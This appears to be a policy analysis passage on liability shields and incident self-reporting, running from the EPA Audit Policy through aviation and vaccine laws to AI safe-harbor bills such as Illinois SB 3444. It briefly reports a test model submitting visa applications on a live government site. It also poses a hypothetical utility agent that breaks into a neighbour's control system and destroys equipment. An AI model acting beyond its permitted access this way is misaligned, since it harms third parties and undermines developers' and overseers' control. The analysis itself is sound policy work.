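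### Which violations companies report

By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the number of disclosures had risen every year. In the EPA's survey of companies that had used the policy, 88% said they would use it again. These figures show that companies liked the policy, which is unsurprising given their large penalty reductions, but they don't show that pollution fell.

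A common objection is that companies report mainly trivial violations, which the penalty formula encourages. The EPA may waive the penalty for economic benefit if the benefit is insignificant, so a company that forgot to file a form can often report the mistake and pay nothing. A company that saved millions by not installing pollution controls would have to pay the millions back, so it is better off staying silent unless it thinks the EPA is fairly likely to catch it.

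The EPA's record is consistent with the objection. By the time it revised the policy in 2000, the agency had never denied credit to a disclosure on the grounds of serious harm or imminent danger. The agency may have been lenient, but companies that had caused serious harm may instead have kept quiet because they knew they wouldn't qualify.

Some minor violations are still worth knowing about. A factory that fails to tell the authorities which chemicals it stores has broken a paperwork rule, but firefighters may need that information. The low share of serious cases would be a bigger problem if the EPA treated a long record of small disclosures as evidence that a company was not hiding serious violations.

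### Whether companies improve after they report

Management professor Michael Toffel and law professor Jodi Short tested whether companies that report their own violations police themselves better. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that facilities that voluntarily disclosed violations later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these facilities, and Toffel and Short concluded that the improvement justified this shift.

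Because facilities chose whether to disclose, it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. A new manager who cares about pollution might order an audit, report what it finds and replace old equipment. That facility would have improved even without the Audit Policy. But whether or not disclosure causes the improvement, a regulator can use it as a sign of good management when deciding where to send inspectors.

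Short and Toffel's earlier study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), examined when industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept a promise to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it.

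The two conditions are compatible because a factory can expect regular inspections without facing a threat over any particular violation. The Audit Policy makes a similar distinction by requiring a company to report a violation before the government is close to discovering it. A company that confesses after investigators arrive may only be trying to reduce its penalty.

Together, however, the two studies suggest that when inspectors respond to a disclosure by inspecting other companies instead, they risk removing some of the pressure that makes companies keep their promises. The first study suggests that this did not ruin the results, but a regulator that stopped inspecting self-reporting companies altogether would be relying only on their promises.

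A 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse also suggests that enforcement encourages audits. According to the EPA, more than 90% of the companies that audited themselves said that one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them. More than half of the respondents said they would expand their audits in return for lower penalties, but saying so didn't commit them to anything, and companies that hope for lower penalties have good reason to say it.

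### State laws that offer immunity or secrecy

Some states offered companies more protection than the EPA did. Immunity laws limit the penalties a state can impose on a company that discloses a violation. Audit privilege laws let the company withhold its audit report from investigators and people who sue.

Supporters of such laws can point out that a company creates evidence its opponents can use when it investigates itself, as Tesla did with its records of driver inattention. A company that expects its audit report to appear in court may decide not to commission one.

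The EPA's milder response to this problem is to lower the company's penalty while keeping the evidence available. Since 1986 it has declined to request audit reports routinely to start investigations, but it can still seek the information if it has independent evidence of a violation.

The EPA firmly opposes the state laws. It argues that they keep people who were harmed from seeing privileged reports, which may contain the cause of a violation, the extent of the damage and the steps needed to prevent another one. In Shavell's terms, this secrecy makes victims less likely to sue, as the encryption exemption does. The EPA also argues that immunity prevents states from imposing penalties that match the seriousness of a violation, a power federal law requires them to have.

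The EPA also considers state privilege and immunity laws unnecessary because its own policy already gives companies enough reason to audit. This claim is harder to assess because the rising number of disclosures shows that many companies would come forward without secrecy, but not how many others stayed silent because they feared lawsuits. The EPA's objections are arguments about incentives and don't establish whether companies in states with these laws audited more or polluted more.

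A state also can't fully protect a company from federal penalties. The EPA reserves the right to bring its own case over a serious violation of federal law, and federal courts unanimously refused to recognize an audit privilege in government investigations.

### The White House demands reports of AI incidents

The US government began to face the same problem with AI in the fall of 2026. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications on a live government website, the White House's AI task force told developers to report such incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays a report that the task force called doing so a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step.

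The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But according to Aydogan, the statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

The reporting system didn't exist yet. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to notify the government. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for companies to prepare for and respond to incidents.

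### The November offer of leniency

The task force took a softer approach when it met on November 12, but published accounts differ on who would benefit.

*白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, cites an anonymous official who said the task force had urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer to encourage AI companies to report major security incidents. The task force thought the old standards for acting on cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

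The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, instead described the relief as being for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, according to a summary of its newsletter in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Under the recommendation, agencies would give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

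Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) is closer to the second account. It cites an administration spokesperson's statement that the task force discussed how to let critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The spokesperson mentioned AI developers separately, in connection with Michael's work on national standards for reporting safety incidents.

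A power company that reports an attack by someone else's AI agent is mainly a victim, though it may have neglected its own security. Relief for the power company might help the government learn about attacks, but it would give the agent's developer no new reason to report anything or build a more controllable system. Relief for the developer would be much closer to the Audit Policy.

Under either account, the task force only made a recommendation, so each agency would have to decide whether to follow it.

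### How the offer compares with the Audit Policy

The published accounts of the November recommendation describe far fewer conditions than the Audit Policy has.

| Feature | Audit Policy | November recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets relief | Companies that violated environmental law | AI developers or companies attacked with AI, depending on the account |
| Amount of relief | All or 75% of the gravity-based penalty | Unspecified limits on regulatory action |
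| Deadline to report | 21 days | None reported |
| Duty to fix the problem | Yes, normally within 60 days | None reported |
| Repeat violations | Excluded | No exclusion reported |
| Serious harm | Excluded | No exclusion reported |
| Duration | No end date | At least 12 months |

The task force's two steps are also hard to reconcile if the relief covers developers. In October it said that disclosure was compulsory, but the relief reportedly goes to companies that report voluntarily, so it is unclear whether a compulsory report would qualify. The EPA avoids this problem by asking whether the company found the violation voluntarily. An AI rule could do the same by giving full relief when a developer's own monitoring catches an agent misbehaving and partial relief when an employee notices by chance.

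Late disclosure is another weakness. Reuters notes that AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them. Under the Audit Policy, a company that waited for an outsider to expose the problem would normally get no reduction in penalties. If AI companies could get a reduction even then, they would have less reason to report before someone caught them.

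The EPA excludes cases of serious harm from penalty relief, which keeps the full threat of punishment for them. But the government may most need a quick report when an AI agent is attacking a hospital and other hospitals could still protect themselves. One compromise would give developers partial relief for reporting a serious incident within hours, and full relief only for near misses, such as an agent that reached an outside system but did no damage.

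The 12-month period probably encourages reporting more than investment. A developer that already knows about an incident can use the relief immediately, but one deciding whether to build an expensive monitoring system can't count on the relief still being available once the system is running.

Reduced penalties also give developers little reason to report unless they expect to be penalized if they stay silent. The October demand specified no penalties, so the threat would have to come from existing law. According to 金融界, the Federal Trade Commission had signaled that it might take legal action against AI companies over product safety. In the EPA example, the full discount made reporting worthwhile only if the company had at least a 20% chance of getting caught. For an AI developer, that chance depends on whether victims, researchers or the government can detect an incident and trace it to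 a particular model.

### Whether private lawsuits continue

The accounts of the November meeting describe limits on regulators' actions but don't mention an end to private lawsuits. An agency's agreement not to impose a penalty doesn't take away a victim's right to sue. The Audit Policy likewise covers only the penalties that the EPA seeks.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that in October the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, although experts warned that American law might not cover rogue agents. If victims can sue, a developer's report to the government might help them prove what happened, so a developer that fears a large damages award could stay silent even if every regulator promised leniency.

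Congress can offer stronger protection than an agency can. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some liability when they share information about digital threats. According to Reuters, it also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. A stopgap keeps the law in force only until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend its protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

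A law of this kind can protect companies for sharing information without excusing the harm that the information reveals. Congress could bar lawsuits against AI developers for sending their incident logs to the government, while still letting victims sue over what an AI agent did. If Congress also made the logs secret, it would recreate the problem that the EPA found in state privilege laws, because victims could still sue but would lose much of the evidence.

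### Protecting the people who look for problems

Self-reporting covers only the problems a company finds and admits to. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors with access to non-public information to verify leading AI developers' safety and security claims. They also recommend targeted safe harbors for auditing and safety research done in good faith.

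This shield would protect people who examine a system, unlike the Audit Policy, which protects the company that broke the rules. A researcher who tests whether an agent will attack other computers may violate the developer's terms of use, and the developer could cut off the researcher's access or sue. Brundage and colleagues address their recommendation to developers as well as policymakers. A developer can promise not to sue such researchers without a new law.

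The main condition is that auditors follow established best practices. This could cause the same problem as the harassment defense, in which judges often accepted an employer's procedures without asking whether they worked. The paper itself warns that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". To prevent this, it proposes an oversight organization that could revoke auditors' accreditation, modeled on the body that supervises auditors of American public companies.

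Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a liability gap. Such a gap could arise if a developer escaped liability because an auditor had approved its system, and the auditor escaped it by having followed best practices. Someone injured by a flaw the auditor missed would then have nobody to sue. Lawmakers could prevent this by shielding the auditor only from claims over its testing, or by leaving the developer fully liable whenever the auditor is protected.

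Audits could also provide some of the pressure that seems to make self-reporting work. The paper calls for automated monitoring between reviews and a new review after major changes such as a serious incident. A developer that expected auditors to examine its logs would have more reason to report an incident before they found it.

The pressure audits create depends on what auditors can check. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, the top two of which they say aren't yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the developer, who could leave out an embarrassing incident. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level. For now, an audit is more likely to catch a careless developer than one determined to hide something.

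## Small aircraft and childhood vaccines: shields that kept makers in the market

The EPA's Audit Policy requires companies to fix their violations in return for lower penalties. Two American laws require much less of manufacturers, because Congress passed them mainly to keep small aircraft and childhood vaccines on the market. Neither law makes a safer design a condition of protection from lawsuits, so they are a useful test of how a liability shield affects safety when it doesn't reward any particular kind of product.

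### An 18-year limit on aircraft lawsuits

A statute of repose ends a manufacturer's liability a fixed number of years after it delivers a product. The U.S. Congress' *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* (1994) set that limit at 18 years for aircraft certified for fewer than 20 passengers, unless they were on a scheduled passenger flight when they crashed. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period, so a company that makes a new engine for a 40-year-old airplane can still be liable for the engine.

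The protection doesn't apply in four situations:

- The manufacturer knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or withheld required information from it, about something that helped cause the harm.
- The victim was a passenger receiving treatment for a medical or other emergency.
- The victim was not aboard the aircraft.
- The manufacturer gave a written warranty that would still apply.

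Every aircraft eventually reaches the age limit, whether its design is good or bad. Supporters reasoned that a serious defect would show up within 18 years. But *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) describes the V-tail Bonanza, which had a history of tail failures that usually led to fatal crashes. Its maker, Beech, denied or obscured the problem for more than 25 years. Rodriguez thinks victims in a similar case could sue under the exception for manufacturers that mislead the FAA. But they would have to state specific facts at the start of the lawsuit, when much of the evidence might still be in the manufacturer's files.

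### Why production recovered, but only partly

American manufacturers' shipments of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, then rose to 2,816 in 2000, according to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors. The industry's trade association, GAMA (2026), counted 3,230 airplanes in 2025, but only 1,782 were piston-engine planes, the kind most private pilots fly. That is about an eighth as many piston aircraft as manufacturers sold in 1978.

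Cessna had stopped making piston aircraft in 1986. Its chief executive called unlimited exposure to lawsuits the "sole reason", although trial lawyers argued that Cessna and Beech had chosen to concentrate on more profitable jets. Lawsuits over Cessna's old airplanes continued, and Rodriguez reports that the company spent almost $25 million a year on its defense over the next eight years. The 1994 law barred many of those claims and limited how long manufacturers could be sued over a new airplane.

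Cessna had promised to resume production if the bill passed, and it opened a new factory in 1996. Piper, another manufacturer, emerged from bankruptcy in 1995. Ed Bolen, who worked on the bill as a Senate aide, recalls in AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) that nobody had wanted to buy Piper because its old liabilities made the company impossible to value. These business decisions are the best evidence that the shield restored supply.

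Factors besides liability contributed to both the slump and the recovery. GAO's experts also blamed the decline on recessions, high prices, a large supply of used airplanes, and competition from other hobbies. They rated the law as the most important reason for the rebound in manufacturing, but they also credited the strong economy and a new system that let businesses buy shares in an aircraft. Shared ownership mostly involved jets, so it can't explain much of the revival in piston aircraft.

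Aircraft did not become much cheaper. In 1987, the three main manufacturers said liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 per airplane. Yet the average price of a new piston aircraft rose by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999, partly because manufacturers were selling more advanced models. A 1997 Cessna 172, a popular training airplane, cost only $3,000 less than the 1986 version after adjusting for inflation.

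Supporters also credit the law with encouraging new designs. Bolen thinks it probably encouraged the founders of Cirrus, who had been selling kits, to build a certified airplane. Cirrus became known for a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft, and Shay reports in *One Aircraft Category Dominates General Aviation Aircraft Deliveries* that the company delivered 797 aircraft in 2025, more than any competitor. But because Cirrus was a new company, the law gave it no protection until its first aircraft turned 18, so the law probably had little effect on the parachute.

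### Pilots became more careful when they could no longer sue

The age limit gave economists an unusual chance to separate users' behavior from manufacturers' behavior. Normally, when manufacturers become less liable, they may spend less on safety while their customers take more care, and the accident rate reflects both changes. But a manufacturer can't redesign an airplane it sold 18 years ago, so if accidents change when the airplane passes the age limit, the design is not the reason.

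Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this to study moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for a loss. Suppose an accident would cost an owner *L* and the owner expects to recover a share *s* of that from the manufacturer. A precaution that lowers the probability of an accident by *d* is then worth

*d* · (1 − *s*) · *L*

to the owner. If *L* is $200,000, *s* is 30% and *d* is 0.1 percentage points, the precaution is worth $140. Once the airplane turns 18, *s* falls to zero and the same precaution is worth $200. An owner who cares only about money would therefore pay for a $170 inspection after the limit but not before it.

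They followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared accidents before and after the law, for aircraft above and below the age limit. They controlled for the aircraft's model, age, year of manufacture and use. Losing the right to sue reduced the yearly probability of an accident by about 11%, from 0.74% to roughly 0.66%.

A second comparison used only the years after the law passed and followed individual aircraft as they turned 18. It found almost the same decline, 11.6%. Helland and Tabarrok found no such effect when they repeated the test as if the law had passed in 1987, so turning 18 doesn't seem to cause the decline on its own. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft showed a 15% decline that was not statistically significant.

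Part of the decline in accidents came from less flying, which lowered the study's measure because it counted accidents per aircraft rather than per hour flown. The share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5%. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by an estimated 67%, but that figure comes from survey averages for whole aircraft models and covers only two years after the law, so the true effect could be much smaller.

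To find out whether pilots also took more precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather. Careful pilots are less likely to have accidents caused by pilot error, so they should be better represented in weather accidents. Among aircraft past the age limit, crews in these accidents became more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the airplane inspected within the past year.

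It is less clear whether serious accidents fell. In the 2008 version of the study, only minor accidents declined. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the published version found a larger overall decline of 13.6%, and that major accidents without a mechanical failure also fell. A big effect on major accidents would be surprising, since pilots already have a strong reason to avoid crashes that could kill them.

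Mechanics' fear of lawsuits may explain some of the change. Lawyers who could no longer sue the manufacturer of an old airplane sued the companies that maintained it instead, and Rodriguez reports that some of those companies' insurance rates tripled. According to AVweb's *More Pilots Report Maintenance Problems*, some repair shops turned away aircraft more than 18 years old. Mechanics may have inspected airplanes more carefully, and owners who couldn't find a mechanic may have stopped flying.

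Liability can also affect safety by changing the age of the fleet. Nelson and Drews (2008) argue in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that liability costs cut sales of new aircraft, which left pilots flying older ones and raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. They argue that the fall in sales also led more people to buy homebuilt airplanes, which crash more often. If they are right, a liability shield that brings new products to market can improve safety without imposing any design requirements. But they attribute the fall in sales to liability in their estimate, and GAO's experts thought several other causes contributed.

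### When the victim can't take precautions

Less manufacturer liability can improve safety only if the people who lose the right to sue can prevent accidents. Pilots often can. GAO found that pilot error causes more than two-thirds of small-aircraft accidents. A passenger can do much less, and a person under the flight path can do nothing. The 1994 law partly reflects this difference by letting people who were not aboard sue no matter how old the aircraft is.

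Helland and Tabarrok warn against applying their result too widely, because regulators oversee aviation closely and pilots have plenty of information about safety. Their study also provides little evidence on whether manufacturers design new aircraft less carefully, because it deliberately holds the design constant.

A company might supervise an AI agent better if it couldn't sue the agent's developer. But the company may know much less about the agent than a pilot knows about an airplane, and some victims would be outsiders, such as the owner of a computer the agent breaks into. A shield that also blocked outsiders' claims against the developer would take away their compensation without helping them protect themselves.

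### A compensation fund for vaccine injuries

A baby can't take precautions against a vaccine's side effects either. In the early 1980s, parents increasingly blamed the DTP vaccine for seizures and lasting disabilities. The vaccine protects against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, or whooping cough, which can kill infants. Later research mostly did not support the claim that the vaccine caused permanent brain damage, although the vaccine did cause fevers and, occasionally, seizures.

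The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011) reports that lawsuits drove two of the three American makers of the DTP vaccine out of the market. Plaintiffs filed only nine product liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. The remaining maker, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems caused shortages in 1984. When vaccine makers leave the market, they harm more people than just their customers, because vaccines prevent outbreaks only if most people get them.

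Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created a no-fault compensation program. A family files its claim against the government in a special court and doesn't have to show that the vaccine was defective. A table lists recognized side effects and how soon they should appear. If an injury matches the table, the government must pay unless it can prove that something else caused the injury. Families can also claim for other injuries, but they must prove that the vaccine caused them.

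A tax on each dose funds the awards. The rate is 75 cents for every disease the dose protects against, so a manufacturer whose vaccines cause fewer injuries pays the same rate as one whose vaccines cause more. Buyers probably bear much of the tax through higher prices.

In return, manufacturers received protection from most lawsuits. A family must go through the program before it can sue for more than $1,000, and may then reject the result and go to court. But the manufacturer is not liable for "unavoidable" side effects if it made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. A manufacturer can still be liable for a contaminated batch, and it loses much of its protection if it commits fraud or withholds information.

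Lederle stayed in the market, and other companies later introduced new pertussis vaccines. But the Act did not end shortages. In 2001, Lederle's owner, Wyeth, stopped making its newer pertussis vaccine, which contributed to another shortage. The Act's effect on prices is hard to isolate because the tax replaced some legal costs and the newer vaccines cost more to make.

### The dispute over who improves the design

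Hannah Bruesewitz had her first seizures within 24 hours of a DTP vaccination in April 1992, when she was about six months old. The compensation program denied her parents' claim, so they sued Wyeth, arguing that Lederle's vaccine, first approved in 1948, had a defective design. The courts had to decide whether a side effect is "unavoidable" if a different design would have prevented it.

The Supreme Court ruled for Wyeth by six votes to two. Justice Scalia's majority opinion reasoned that a differently designed vaccine could always avoid a particular side effect, so the word "unavoidable" in the Act would mean nothing if plaintiffs could challenge the design. The Act therefore blocks all design-defect claims. The majority also thought manufacturers would have had little reason to return to the market if Congress had taxed their vaccines and left them exposed to the same lawsuits.

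Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, would have protected a manufacturer only when no feasible alternative design would eliminate the side effect without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. She worried that otherwise nobody would make companies keep up with scientific progress. The majority answered that the Act gives federal agencies the job of promoting better designs. It also objected that judges would have no way to decide how much protection against disease a safer vaccine could sacrifice.

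The trial judge had been more optimistic about manufacturers. According to a Harvard Law Review comment, *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), he thought Congress wanted them to improve safety while remaining immune from design claims. Immunity alone gives them no financial reason to do so, so improvement depends on regulators, customers and competition.

### What the new pertussis vaccine shows

The old vaccine contained whole killed pertussis bacteria. The newer acellular vaccine, DTaP, contains only a few purified parts of the bacteria and causes fewer fevers, sore arms and seizures. Japan introduced acellular vaccines in 1981, after the deaths of two infants damaged public trust in the old one. American regulators approved acellular vaccines for older children's booster doses in 1991 and for infants in 1996, and federal advisers recommended them for all childhood doses in 1997. Wyeth stopped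 making the old vaccine in 1998.

Manufacturers therefore made a major design change after Congress had shielded them. This is evidence against the strongest version of Sotomayor's worry, but it doesn't show that liability was irrelevant. Work on the new vaccine began before the Act, while lawsuits were still a serious threat. Manufacturers also couldn't be sure that the Act blocked design claims until the Supreme Court ruled that it did in 2011, long after the switch.

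Liability might have made the switch to acellular vaccines happen sooner, but probably not by much. An acellular vaccine for infants needed large trials, and the US National Institutes of Health funded some of them in Italy and Sweden during the 1990s. When Hannah Bruesewitz was vaccinated, no acellular vaccine was approved in the United States for babies her age.

The new design's protection also fades faster, which has contributed to outbreaks of whooping cough among older children. A child who suffers a side effect has an obvious company to sue, but one who catches whooping cough years later would struggle to prove that a longer-lasting vaccine would have prevented it. Lawsuits over design could therefore push companies to reduce side effects even if the total harm from disease and side effects rose. This supports the majority's doubts about asking juries to make the comparison.

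Injury claims don't show which vaccine did more good. HRSA, the federal agency that runs the compensation program, counts 3,986 petitions over DTP and 889 over DTaP and its combinations in its *Data & Statistics* (2026). But the program received more than 4,200 petitions of all kinds in 1990 and 1991, when families could still claim for injuries that predated the program. The DTP total therefore includes many years of older cases.

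### Who fixed the defects and paid the victims

Regulators ordered some of the safety improvements that the aircraft law did not require. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires owners to inspect, repair or limit the use of a dangerous aircraft, whatever its age. Rodriguez notes that owners of older V-tail Bonanzas had to modify the tails and inspect them more often. Other directives required checks of the Cessna 210's fuel system and limited the weight of the Cessna 411, which had too little power to fly fully loaded on one engine.

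These orders work only if regulators learn about defects. A USA Today investigation, summarized in IRE's *Unfit for flight*, found that manufacturers had concealed problems and that some defective parts stayed in use for decades. The manufacturers' association called the story "sensationalistic" and pointed to a falling rate of fatal accidents, according to AVweb's *'USA Today' GA Safety Investigation Ignites Controversy*. The accident rate was already falling before 1994, so the decline doesn't show whether the shield left defects in place. Lawsuits sometimes uncover documents that regulators never see, and fewer of these documents come out when makers become immune from suits over old aircraft.

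The aircraft law also created no fund for people it prevents from suing. By contrast, the vaccine program had by August 2026 found 13,310 petitions eligible for compensation and dismissed 13,360. It had paid about $5 billion to claimants and $650 million for lawyers, whom it often pays even when a claim fails. Most compensated claims now involve flu vaccines. Among claims filed from 2006 to 2024, the program compensated about two for every million doses distributed. Many of these claims were settled without the government accepting that the vaccine had caused the injury.

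The program is slower than Congress intended. The Act generally gave the court's officials 240 days to decide a claim, but HRSA says a decision now takes two to three years on average. The program is still far more generous than the separate federal program for emergency products such as pandemic vaccines, whose makers also have broad legal protection. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by June 2026 the emergency program had decided 8,004 claims and compensated 90 people. Stricter rules don't fully explain the difference, because some claimants had not submitted the required medical records.

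The newsletter Hyperdimensional lists the COVID vaccine among the innovations that benefited from limited liability. A similar shield might keep some AI developers in the market, but it would not by itself compensate victims or reveal defects. A tax on AI developers could fund compensation, and unlike the flat vaccine tax, it could charge more for systems that cause more harm or that people can't easily stop. Variable rates would be hard to set before anyone had much data on accidents, but they would give developers a financial reason to improve their designs even if victims couldn't sue them.

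## What AI safe harbor laws and bills ask of developers

The vaccine program protects manufacturers from most lawsuits but pays injured people from a fund. The main American bills and laws that limit AI developers' liability have no such fund. Instead, they require developers to publish documents, follow a standard or pass an outside review. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, offers the broadest protection, because it would apply to the worst disasters an AI system could cause.

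### How the Illinois bill works

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. The bill covers "frontier models", which it defines as models that took more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million in computing costs to train. Developers of these models could avoid liability for "critical harms".

A critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have caused or materially enabled it in one of two ways:

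- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- through conduct that involved "no meaningful human intervention" and would have been a crime if a person had done it

To receive the protection, a developer must meet three conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
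- It published a transparency report when it released the model, with a summary of its risk assessments and what it did about the risks.

The protocol must summarize seven topics, including testing, cybersecurity, and how the developer will monitor a model it deploys. The bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, the protocol must explain "whether and how" the developer will use outside assessors, so a developer could write that it won't use any. The developer may also redact trade secrets and proprietary information.

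The developer has to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. A developer that promised to monitor the model for dangerous behavior but stopped a month after release could argue that it still qualifies. And if a developer doesn't reasonably foresee that a new model will differ materially from one it has already evaluated, it doesn't have to publish anything new.

### Shortcuts to compliance

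A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify in either of two other ways. It can agree to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice for general-purpose models. Or it can sign an agreement that lets a US federal agency access and evaluate its models and release information about those that are already public.

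The European route has some force because EU officials gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, as Jahangir discusses with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. The federal route requires a developer to allow an evaluation of its model, but the model doesn't have to pass. Even if the agency found the model dangerous, the developer could release it and keep the protection unless a court considered the release reckless.

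A separate clause in SB 3444 lets developers qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California and New York already have safety laws for frontier developers, so a company that obeys one of them might qualify in Illinois without doing anything new. OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed the EU's code of practice and testing agreements with a federal agency before the bill existed. Like the harassment defense, the bill would mostly reward companies for procedures they already had.

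### Protection for the most autonomous harms

SB 3444's coverage is almost the reverse of Aguirre's scheme. He would shield developers that stay below a compute threshold, and he would also shield passive systems. The bill protects only developers above a compute threshold and, except in weapons cases, only when an AI system acts without meaningful human involvement.

The drafters probably meant only to describe AI systems that act outside human control. But if a person had reviewed the system's actions, the resulting disaster might not count as a critical harm, and the developer would face ordinary liability. A developer could therefore lose protection by adding supervision that makes a system more controllable.

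Requiring the conduct to be criminal has a similar effect. A developer could qualify if its agent broke into a power company's computers, but might not if the agent made an innocent mistake with them. The definition would still cover some mistakes, because it includes crimes of negligence.

### A careless developer and a $3 billion blackout

Suppose a developer sells an agent that helps electric utilities restore power. The developer promises in its protocol to test models for dangerous hacking ability, and it does. But it tests the model without the software tools that customers will give it. A reasonably careful developer would have included those tools, but nobody at the company notices the problem.

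During a storm, the agent breaks into a neighboring utility's control system to reroute power and destroys $3 billion worth of equipment. The developer was careless but not reckless, because recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. The table shows what the developer might owe if the victims prove carelessness.

| Version of the accident | Does SB 3444 protect the developer? | Most it could owe in compensation |
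|---|---|---|
| As described | Yes | $0 |
| The damage is $900 million | No, the harm is too small | $900 million |
| A utility employee reviewed and approved the agent's plan | Probably not, because a person was meaningfully involved | $3 billion, less any share the court assigns to the utility |
| A tester warned managers about the risk, and they ignored the warning | Probably not, because they were reckless | $3 billion |

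The developer pays less for $3 billion of damage than for $900 million. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm also uses a $1 billion threshold, but makes developers strictly liable above it.

The protection also weakens the incentive to run better tests. Suppose testing with the tools costs $5 million and lowers the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. The tests are worth the cost because they reduce expected harm by $15 million. Under a negligence rule that worked perfectly, a developer that skipped them would face an expected payment of $30 million. Under SB 3444 it would face none, although it might still run the tests to protect its reputation.

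Better testing could put a developer's protection at risk. A developer that finds a danger and releases the model anyway is more likely to count as reckless than one that never looked. The knowledge condition in copyright's safe harbor similarly gave websites a reason not to search for piracy.

### OpenAI for, Anthropic against

OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). It also hoped that state laws would shape a national framework.

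Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and supported a rival, SB 3261. SB 3261 would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and would create a system for reporting incidents. It would also make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

The rival bill weakens the case for offering developers legal protection in exchange for safety plans. If a legislature can require developers to publish their plans, it doesn't need to give up victims' claims to get them. OpenAI could answer that a company has more reason to write a serious plan when its legal protection depends on the plan, but SB 3444 has no test of whether a plan is serious.

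Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities regardless of their state of mind. She thought it would be very hard to prove that a developer had intentionally caused an AI disaster.

The bill was still in a Senate committee in early April 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), and its committee deadline had moved to April 24. Experts told Munis that month the bill was unlikely to pass.

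### Other shields for AI developers

Several other proposals and two state laws offer narrower protection. Haykel calls this approach a "carrot", in contrast to the "stick" of ordinary liability, and notes that immunity could in principle encourage companies to be open about their practices.

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documents about its model and tell professionals about the model's known limits and failures. NBC News reports that the bill would not protect developers from liability for recklessness or willful misconduct. Lummis said professionals would remain "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make". Judging by the radiologists who followed wrong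 suggestions, many professionals would be responsible for errors they are unlikely to catch.

California's SB 813 would let private organizations certify AI systems, and certification would help a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage. Policy researcher Dean Ball proposes something similar in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, a developer could choose to have a private body check that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would receive protection from tort liability when users misuse its models.

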